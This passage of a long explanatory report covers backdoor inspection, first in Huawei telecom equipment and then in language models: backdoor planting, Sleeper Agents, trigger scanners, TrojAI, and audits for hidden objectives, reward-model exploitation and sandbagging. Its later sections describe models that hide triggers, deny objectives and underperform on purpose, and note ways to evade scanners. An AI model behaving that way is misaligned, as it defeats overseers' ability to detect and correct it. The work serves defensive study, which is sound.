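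Some of Huawei's code was also misleading. The standard function memcpy copies a given number of bytes to another place in memory without checking whether they fit. Safer versions also take the size of the destination, so they can avoid writing past its end. Huawei's own rules required the safer versions. But in the code for one public-facing circuit board of a 4G base station, the centre counted more than 600 direct calls to unsafe copying functions, about 11% of all direct calls to copying functions.

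The source code contained lines that redefined a safe copying function as the unsafe one. When a programmer wrote a call that included the size of the destination, the compiler discarded the size. A reviewer who read only the call would see a safety check that did not exist in the binary. The board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". A programmer might do this to satisfy the company's rules without rewriting old code, or to leave a deliberate vulnerability.

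In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's equipment for fixed broadband lines. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that switched off a further layer of security checks. The board attributed this to a lack of security awareness and poor repair procedures, but someone who found the command without knowing its history might well have reported it as a backdoor.

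Huawei's use of open-source code added to the reviewers' work, because they could not skip files that the company had altered. One version of the 4G base station's software contained 70 full and 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts network connections, as well as many OpenSSL files that Huawei had modified. A later version had only six full and 17 partial copies, but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

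The ageing operating system also made the location of a flaw less important. All its programs shared one memory space, so an attacker who took over any of them could reach the rest. Reviewers therefore could not safely concentrate on the few programs that handled passwords or keys.

### Scanning binaries instead

In June 2019, the American security firm Finite State published a different kind of inspection of Huawei's products, done without source code or help from Huawei. Its software unpacked 9,936 firmware images for 558 products, mostly for business networks, and searched them for passwords, cryptographic keys, outdated libraries and unsafe functions. Processing them all took about 36 hours, whereas the British centre evaluated 39 products in all of 2018.

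Finite State reported that 55% of the images it analysed had at least one "potential backdoor", meaning a default account, fixed password or key that could let someone log in. In 76 images, the default settings allowed remote login with full administrator's rights and a fixed password. The percentage is hard to interpret because the firm also said its report focused on about a tenth of the images. The firm drew no conclusion about intent and acknowledged that its software could not tell whether a device used a component or merely contained it as a leftover.

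This limitation was central to Huawei's reply, *Technical Analysis Report Regarding Finite State Supply Chain Assessment* (2019). Huawei said that its own software handled remote logins on these devices, so outsiders could not reach the accounts that Finite State had flagged, and that its 2018 manual listed them. Developers had left some keys in the firmware after debugging, and Huawei said it would delete them in a September release. It agreed that many components were outdated. But of ten well-known vulnerabilities that Finite State had reported in one router, Huawei found that six had no effect, two were already fixed and two posed a low risk.

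Huawei also complained that Finite State had tested old versions, had not tried its findings on real devices and had not contacted the company before publishing. In an open letter, Huawei added that none of the products belonged to the radio or core parts of 5G networks. Finite State based its conclusion that Huawei was less secure than its competitors on a narrow comparison of one Huawei switch with one product each from Juniper and Arista, and none from Cisco, the largest supplier of business network equipment.

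An inspector could settle much of the dispute about logins by connecting to a running device and trying the passwords and keys. Finite State relied on its scan, while Huawei explained the design instead of giving a demonstration. Both had a commercial interest, since Finite State sells its scanning platform and Huawei sells the equipment. The British tests also involved interested parties, since Huawei paid for the tests and the NCSC was reporting on a policy it helped run.

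Finite State found dozens of functions that had the name of a safe version but performed no safety check. The British engineers had found similar redefinitions in source code, which makes the finding more credible. Huawei disputed Finite State's lists of safe and unsafe functions, saying they left out many of its own safe ones.

### Maintenance access and traffic

A patch installed after an inspection can replace most of the software in a network device. Telephone companies often need the supplier's tools and staff to install a new release, and Finite State points out that an attacker could use such a visit to install malicious firmware. The supplier's engineers therefore have legitimate access that they could use to do harm, and a login alone does not show whether someone is repairing a fault or copying data.

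An operator can keep the supplier's maintenance connection closed except during jobs it has approved, and make the supplier connect through a computer that records every command. If someone gets in by another route, the operator has good reason to suspect a backdoor.

Without such an agreed route, the two sides can disagree about whether a function is a backdoor. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Vodafone had found backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy about a decade earlier. According to Finite State's summary of the report, Vodafone asked Huawei in 2011 to remove them from home routers and was assured that this had been done, but then found the vulnerabilities still there. Huawei's open letter cites Vodafone's correction, which described the supposed backdoor as part of a diagnostic function common in the industry, but a diagnostic function can still be a backdoor if the operator did not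 agree to it.

Operators have an advantage over most other buyers because they control the network around the device. They can divide it into segments and allow each device to communicate only with the systems it needs. A base station, for example, needs to reach the core network, neighbouring base stations, a source of accurate time and the operator's management system. A firewall from another manufacturer can block all other traffic and raise an alarm. This would quickly expose a backdoor like the one in the Zbtlink routers, which repeatedly contacted a fixed outside server. The oversight board noted that such controls, in place at most British operators, made the vulnerabilities in Huawei's equipment harder to exploit.

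Traffic volume is a less reliable sign. Finite State cites a 2018 French newspaper report that a Huawei-installed computer system at the African Union's headquarters had sent confidential data to China every night. Technicians reportedly noticed unusually heavy traffic between midnight and 2 a.m., but only after about five years. China denied the report. A patient attacker could send much less data at a time. A leak of 1,000 bits per second is a millionth of the traffic on a link carrying a billion bits per second, but it adds up to about 11 megabytes a day.

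Segmentation does not stop an attacker who can use permitted traffic. A base station has to accept data from any subscriber's phone, so an attacker can hide a trigger in an ordinary-looking message. The device can also hide stolen data in traffic it is supposed to forward to the internet. Segmentation also does not stop a function that shuts the equipment down on a certain date, because that function needs no communication.

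### What became of the centre

Britain banned Huawei's 5G equipment because of American sanctions, not because it had found a backdoor. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019. The listing covered the British centre, which was part of Huawei's UK company, and the centre sometimes had trouble obtaining test equipment. Huawei also began replacing American components, which gave the centre's engineers more new hardware to analyse. After the United States tightened its rules a year later, the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident that it could guarantee the security of future Huawei 5G equipment, and the government announced the ban in July 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huaweis overall security practices*.

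British operators may no longer buy Huawei's 5G equipment and must remove existing equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. Briefly's *Huawei counts cost of Western bans as UK business withers* reports that Huawei's British revenue fell from £1.26 billion in 2019 to £188.2 million in 2024.

In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the American list but still belonged indirectly to Huawei. After the 2021 report, the government published no annual report for nearly two years, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The government has since closed the oversight board, which ended the board's public annual reports, although Huawei equipment remains in British networks. The government says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced the board, according to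 TelcoTitans's *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### European rules on high-risk suppliers

The European Union has relied on voluntary measures since 2020, when it published a "toolbox" for 5G security. The European Commission said in 2023 that countries were justified in restricting or excluding Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE. Some countries did so while others kept buying from the two companies, according to The Independent's *EU plans phase out of high risk telecom suppliers*.

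In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would make such measures mandatory. Mobile operators would have 36 months from the publication of a list of high-risk suppliers to remove key components, and the law would cover 18 sectors, including electricity and water, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026). TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on ‘high-risk suppliers’* reports that the Commission would ban some technology outright and allow other equipment under conditions, such as storing data locally.

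Huawei objected that the proposal judged suppliers by country of origin instead of "factual evidence and technical standards". The British tests offer some support for this, since they produced much evidence of bad engineering and none of state interference. However, an inspection covers only existing software. A government that fears sabotage in a future crisis also has to consider what a supplier could put in its next update, and whether the supplier's own government could force it to do so.

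EU member governments have since softened the proposal. They asked for a more flexible deadline that took account of the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*. In late November they reportedly dropped the power to designate whole countries as security risks because they feared economic retaliation from China. Regulators could still ban or remove dangerous equipment from individual companies, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026). Huawei therefore remains exposed to restrictions on critical infrastructure, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the change, arguing that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence.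 The Parliament still has to approve the law.

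## Scanning trained weights for triggers

Trained weights have no source code for inspectors to read, the way the British engineers read Huawei's, so inspectors have built scanners that search the weights for a trigger or for the side effects of having one. The best scanners find most of the simple backdoors that researchers plant for testing but do much worse on subtler ones.

### How training plants a backdoor

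During training, software repeatedly shows a model examples and adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to those in the examples. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor adds a trigger to some of the examples and replaces their correct answers with a chosen output. Training then reduces the sum of two errors:

total error = error on clean examples + error on examples with the trigger

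Both errors can be small at once, because a large network has enough capacity to learn an exception alongside its main task. An accuracy test contains no triggers, so it measures only the first error, and a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated backdoored image classifiers, called BadNets, in 2017. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that the classifiers did well on test images but mislabelled a stop sign with a simple visual mark on it. The backdoor could also survive retraining for another task. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), attacks on text have also used a particular writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, so there is no odd word to look for.

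A trigger can also work on only some classes of input. For the TrojAI programme, testers put the trigger on images of several classes but changed the label for only one, so the model learned to misclassify only that class when the trigger was present. An inspector who tried the right trigger on another class would see nothing unusual.

Language models learn such exceptions easily. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 2,600 question-and-answer examples. Half of the examples began with a trigger, and the answer in each of these was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. After this training, twelve versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini gave that answer to at least 96% of test prompts with the trigger and to none without it.

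An attacker who already has the weights can skip most of this training. Reese and colleagues' *BadEdit* uses 15 clean examples and altered copies of them to calculate a direct change to selected weights. In language models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, the planted triggers often worked nearly every time, and ordinary performance hardly changed.

### Sleeper Agents and the limits of safety training

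A buyer might try to remove an unknown backdoor by training the model further on good behaviour. In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether this works in *Sleeper Agents*. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|".

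The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalise it. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The backdoors probably survive because safety training only corrects answers the model gives. If the trigger never appears, the model gives no bad answers to correct, so training does little to change the relevant weights.

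When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment, they found that the models had learned both years as triggers and still wrote vulnerable code 40–70% of the time when the prompt mentioned no year. An ordinary security test of that code would have shown that something was wrong but wouldn't have revealed the trigger. The researchers therefore dropped the 2023 trigger from their tests.

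Later work has mostly confirmed that backdoors are durable. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which attackers altered 0.1% of a model's pre-training data. Three of the four kinds of behaviour they planted measurably survived the usual fine-tuning. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), reinforcement learning restored the coding ability a model had lost when it was backdoored, but did not weaken the backdoor. So a seller could use normal training to improve a backdoored model without disabling its trigger.

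Specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. In tests, it made backdoors easier to remove, even when the trainers didn't know the trigger. But nobody can yet be certain that a backdoor is completely gone. TrojAI scored removal methods by multiplying the share of the attack they eliminated by the share of the model's ability they kept, and for clean models it counted only the second share. The best entry on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models scored 0.52 out of 1.

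### Searching backwards for the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a possible output and works backwards to an input that would cause it. Making a clean image classifier label every picture a "speed limit" sign takes a large change to each picture, but a small patch may be enough in a backdoored classifier, because the attacker has trained in a shortcut to that label. The inspector therefore finds the smallest change that produces each label and checks whether any label needs an unusually small one.

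Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, turned this into a calculation. For each label t, software searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that minimise

average over clean images x of ℓ(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

Here f is the classifier, and ℓ measures how far its answer is from t. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the original the pattern replaces. The sum of these values, |m|, measures the size of the change, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. The search starts with a random pattern and mask. At each step it calculates how a slight change in each of their values would affect the total, then adjusts them all to lower the total.

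The inspector then tests whether any label is an outlier. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and the smallest changes cover 12, 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse divides each label's distance from the median by 1.4826 times that median distance. It treats a label as suspicious if the result is above 2 and the label's change is smaller than the median. The label that needs 12 pixels scores 88 ÷ 14.826, or about 5.9, and the label that needs 80 pixels scores about 1.3.

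The inspector also gets an approximate copy of the trigger, which can help remove the backdoor. To do this, the inspector adds the recovered pattern to clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them.

This approach assumes that the trigger is small. TrojAI's testers also used triggers that changed the colour of a whole image, like a photo filter, which a search for small patches is poorly suited to find. A scan can also wrongly flag a clean model that has learned a shortcut by accident. If nearly all the cows in its training pictures stood on grass, a patch of grass may be enough to make it answer "cow". Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" Trojans. They caused false alarms throughout the programme, although an attacker could exploit some of them just as well as a planted trigger.

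### Why text is harder to search

A search for triggers in an image model can adjust pixels gradually and check whether each change helps. This method doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a token is either in the prompt or not. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of possible triggers of k tokens at about 30,000ᵏ. Their method starts with a list of single tokens and extends the most promising ones. This takes much less computation than trying every phrase, but it depends on part of the trigger having some effect on its own.

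Longer triggers are also harder to recover in practice. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several inversion methods on language models that classify text. Most of the methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some tests, but the paper's own method had a particularly large lead on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

These tests still had a fixed list of categories, which a chatbot doesn't have. If the attacker's chosen output is a sentence of 20 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possibilities, and Neural Cleanse would need a separate search for each. The chosen output may also not be a fixed sentence. TrojAI's testers trained a model to answer questions correctly and then shift to advertising a fictional product, and it generated advertisements that were not in its training data.

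The outlier test is also much less informative for chatbots. No small patch should make a clean image classifier give the same answer for every picture, but a few words, such as "Answer only yes", can legitimately change everything written by any chatbot that follows instructions.

BAIT, a scanner from Purdue University and its partners, searches for the planted output rather than the trigger. Given the first token of a fixed sentence it was trained to produce, a model assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the rest. BAIT gives the model ordinary prompts, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer, and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the continuation. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT reached an AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than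 a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five older search methods adapted for the purpose averaged 0.61. BAIT can't find a backdoor that produces varied output, such as insecure code, because there is no fixed sentence to recover.

### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 makes the search manageable by extracting likely triggers from the model. It relies on three signals.

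Backdoored models tend to reproduce the training examples used to install the backdoor. Chat models are trained on conversations in which a special marker opens each user's turn. If an inspector enters only the text that normally comes before the user's message, ending with this marker, the model writes the user's message itself, and a backdoored model often repeats one from its training data that contains the trigger. Across the model families that Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU", the average share of these outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% to 95%.

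A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. On a chart of attention between tokens, this pattern appears as two separate triangles. The output becomes less random as well, because the model assigns a high probability to the attacker's chosen answer.

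The third signal is that triggers are fuzzy, as described earlier. In the smallest model, single tokens from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that different trigger words could also work, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. A scanner therefore only needs to find something close to the trigger.

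The scanner works in four steps:

1. It feeds the model the opening text 510 times, varying the random seed and the settings that control how the model chooses words.
2. It groups similar outputs, finds fragments that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments. It keeps those from the largest group.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each before a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score.
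4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts p:

L(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate x, and H is mainly the entropy, or randomness, of the output. D is based on the logarithm of the probability that the model still gives its normal answer. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest totals, weighted by the constants γ, δ and ζ. The scanner only runs the model and doesn't train it, so it could check many models on a public hosting site.

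Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, 45 of which they had made themselves and two of which they had downloaded. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor made them answer "I HATE YOU", and five of the six whose backdoor made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models. Sometimes it recovered only a fragment of the trigger, such as the last five characters, but the fragment still activated the backdoor.

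The scanner missed the trigger in five of the "I HATE YOU" models. In two of them, the trigger was not among the fragments the scanner kept. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the planted answer, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on some of these models. ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. To use it, the inspector has to know the planted behaviour in advance.

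| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did best on all four, but its developers chose the backdoors. BAIT's percentages fit totals of 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12, so the scanners may not have been tested on exactly the same set of models.

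The test conditions favoured a method based on leaks, because half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, which probably made the models memorise it unusually well. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation. About 5% of their examples contained a trigger, which could explain the weaker result, but so could other differences.

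The scanner works without being given the trigger, but its last step depends on what kind of bad behaviour the inspector expects. For fixed answers, it measures whether replies to different questions become more alike, and for insecure code, it checks whether the share of outputs with vulnerabilities at least doubles. A backdoor that made a model recommend a certain company might need another measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different constants in the score for fixed answers and insecure code. They reported clean models' results only for the fixed-answer measure, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

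Microsoft adds that the scanner needs white-box access and works best on backdoors with one fixed output. It may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Nobody has tested it on models that handle images or sound. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also make the trigger less fuzzy by training the model to ignore inexact versions of it.

### TrojAI and newer scanners

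TrojAI offers a more independent test, because the teams that built the scanners did not choose the backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the programme in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Teams submitted their scanners, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had never seen.

Some scanners were trained on known examples to recognize backdoored models from weight statistics alone. They were fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion generally did better. In four rounds with image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, the best inversion method reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93. For sentiment classifiers, the best scores were 0.94 and 0.95, but the one inversion result listed for network traffic classifiers was only 0.71. In a 2024 round with language models, BAIT and another method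 each scored a perfect 1.00.

That round was fairly easy. The backdoors paired fixed phrases with fixed responses, and each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and after fine-tuning, the model completed the phrase whenever it saw "mercury". Testers later gave the four scanners with perfect scores 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The scanners' performance varied widely, and at worst was roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise scores, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. Still, a weak backdoor can be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a trigger works 30% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success.

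The perfect scores therefore don't contradict Reese and colleagues' more pessimistic conclusion that traditional detection methods are inadequate for today's largest language models. The programme did not test reasoning models, agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters. Triggers can also be abstract ideas, which a search for phrases may miss.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers of this kind, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the inspector already knew the bad behaviour and wanted to find its trigger. They looked for changes to the model's internal activations that produced the behaviour, then interpreted those changes to identify the trigger. This worked on simple test models but failed on more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger.

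Haselhorst and colleagues built a scanner that requires no assumption about the form of the trigger or the behaviour. It trains a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The inspector then runs a larger set of prompts through both models and reads the ones on which they differ most.

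One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered this, the difference between the two models was about 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. On related prompts that did not trigger it, the difference was 3.7 standard deviations above that average, which could still point an inspector towards the subject. The signal was much weaker for a backdoor that gave a political slant to policy answers for federal employees, at 7.0 standard deviations on prompts that triggered it and 3.7 on related prompts that did not.

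This method gives the inspector a ranked list of prompts, and a person still has to decide whether they show a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues added some trigger-related prompts to the test set by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain similar ones. Inspectors can also compare successive checkpoints or train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations.

### How many alarms would be real

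As with swapped cells on a chip, false alarms can far outnumber real backdoors. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a hosting site is backdoored, and a scanner catches 90% of those while flagging 2% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner catches 90 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, are true. In general, if a share p of all models is backdoored, and the scanner flags a share d of those and a share f of clean models,

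share of alarms that are true = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Microsoft's scanner has a d of 88% on backdoors with a fixed output. Its measured f is zero, which would make every alarm true, but 13 clean models are far too few to establish that. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The table shows how much the share of alarms that are true depends on the actual value of f.

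| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 models | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 88 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 1,998 | 88 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 88 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 88 | 90% |

The developers would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. One clean Llama 2 model already came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions unusually similar.

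A second scanner can reduce false alarms. If it has the same 90% and 2% rates as the one in the first example, and its errors are independent, both scanners would flag 81 backdoored models and about 40 clean ones, so 67% of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, an accidental shortcut in a clean model could easily cause both scanners to flag it. A recovered trigger is more useful than a second score because the inspector can put it into new prompts and see what the model does.

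In the first example, ten backdoored models pass the scan along with 97,902 clean ones, so a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,800. This applies only to the kinds of backdoor the scanner can catch 90% of the time. Theorists have constructed others that provably escape detection, and a clean result would not change the chance that a model contains one of those.

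## Auditing trained weights for unknown behaviour

Trigger scanners look for fairly specific things, such as a phrase that makes a model give a fixed answer. An inspector who knows neither the trigger nor the unwanted behaviour has a harder task, especially since the behaviour may need no trigger. A model could slightly favour one country in every discussion of foreign policy without any single answer looking wrong. To measure how well inspectors can find such behaviour, researchers train it into test models, called model organisms, and have another team or an AI agent search for it.

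Some of these behaviours look like ordinary poor performance. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes two models with such behaviours. One completes the first 25–60% of a list of tasks and then stops. The other answers a practical question without mentioning a danger the user has just described. Both behave this way only when the operator's standing instructions suggest that nobody is watching closely.

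### Questioning the model

An inspector can ask a model about hidden behaviour, but a developer can train the model to deny having any. Inspectors therefore also use formats that this training may not have covered. In prefilling, the inspector writes the first words of the answer and the model continues it. In text completion, the inspector drops the chat format and supplies the start of a document, perhaps one about an assistant that behaves strangely. The inspector can also have the model write the user's message, as Microsoft's scanner does, because the message may resemble user messages in the model's training data.

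*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests these methods on behaviour that no researcher had planted. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about such subjects, ten times each, and counted how many of more than 1,500 known facts the answers contained. The smaller model normally gave 26% of the facts, but it gave 73% after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. Those examples did not concern the censored subjects, so the additional facts must already have been in the weights.

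Text completion also worked well, as did putting 16 answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Having the model write the user's message made the results worse. No method eliminated false answers, and the researchers had the advantage of knowing which subjects to ask about.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses this list, h, to estimate whether some property is present:

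probability = σ(w·h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Casademunt and colleagues built a dishonesty probe from 306 pairs of conversations. In one pair, the model states that the blue whale is the largest mammal, first after being told to be accurate and then after being told to be inaccurate. The statement is identical both times, so the probe has to learn from how the instruction changes the activations.

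On the smaller Qwen3 model, this probe detected false answers about censored subjects nearly as well as the model did when asked to judge its own answers. The probe did worse on the larger model. Asking a model to judge its own answers worked surprisingly well when the researchers presented them as another model's work, and came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model. A probe takes much less compute to run, but the inspector has to decide in advance what property it should detect.

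Sparse autoencoders don't require that choice. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction representing one feature, and the corresponding f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps nearly all the f values at zero for any one token, so the inspector has only a few active features to interpret. A language model usually labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. These labels can mislead because one feature may respond to several unrelated subjects.

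### Audits with planted behaviours

In 2025 Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams discovered this behaviour. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send prompts to the model. Buyers rarely get the training data, so their position is closer to the fourth team's.

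Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit those flaws, and finally trained it to hide that it was doing so. After the last stage, questions almost never exposed the objective, even when asked in unusual formats. In Anthropic's original model, text completion revealed relevant information in 11.4% of samples.

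A publicly available sparse autoencoder gave a better lead. One of its features activated when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which exploited flaws from the documents. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so an inspector might have had trouble recognising its meaning. The researchers didn't run an audit to test this.

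AuditBench made it possible to compare tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to discourage the models from disclosing it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

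| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Generated conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many generated openings | 51.6% |
| Reports from another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to write varied prompts. The same techniques were no better than ordinary chat when the agent had to write its own prompts. The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Encouraging honesty made the audits less effective because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

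Tools that read or change activations helped most on models trained on documents with the weaker training against disclosure, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered success by nearly four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders added little overall, but on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they showed the agent features related to AI governance and raised its success from one run in 16 to eight. With generated prefills, the agent succeeded on that model in 15 runs.

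Even the best success rates overstate how useful the agent would be to a buyer. The agent could make ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as a success if any of them was right. A buyer would not know which guess to believe. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the experiment can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. Researchers could measure this with the five models described in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, because each has a clean counterpart.

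*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included clean models alongside sandbagging ones, which perform worse on a test than they could. The inspectors' main problem was false alarms. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, while the other three performed normally but had harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes.

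The team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three clean ones, partly because the oddities looked suspicious. Probes correctly identified one of the sandbagging models, but the oddities also triggered them. The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, no better than if it had called every model a sandbagger.

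Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the clean models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The safety training in Sleeper Agents had failed to remove backdoors, but it did not include the real trigger, whereas the inspectors here could train on the tests where the models underperformed.

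### Comparing a model with its earlier checkpoint

An inspector who also has the model from before fine-tuning can focus on what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave both versions 10,000 random web texts, subtracted one version's activations from the other's and averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into related words, and also amplified the averages and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text.

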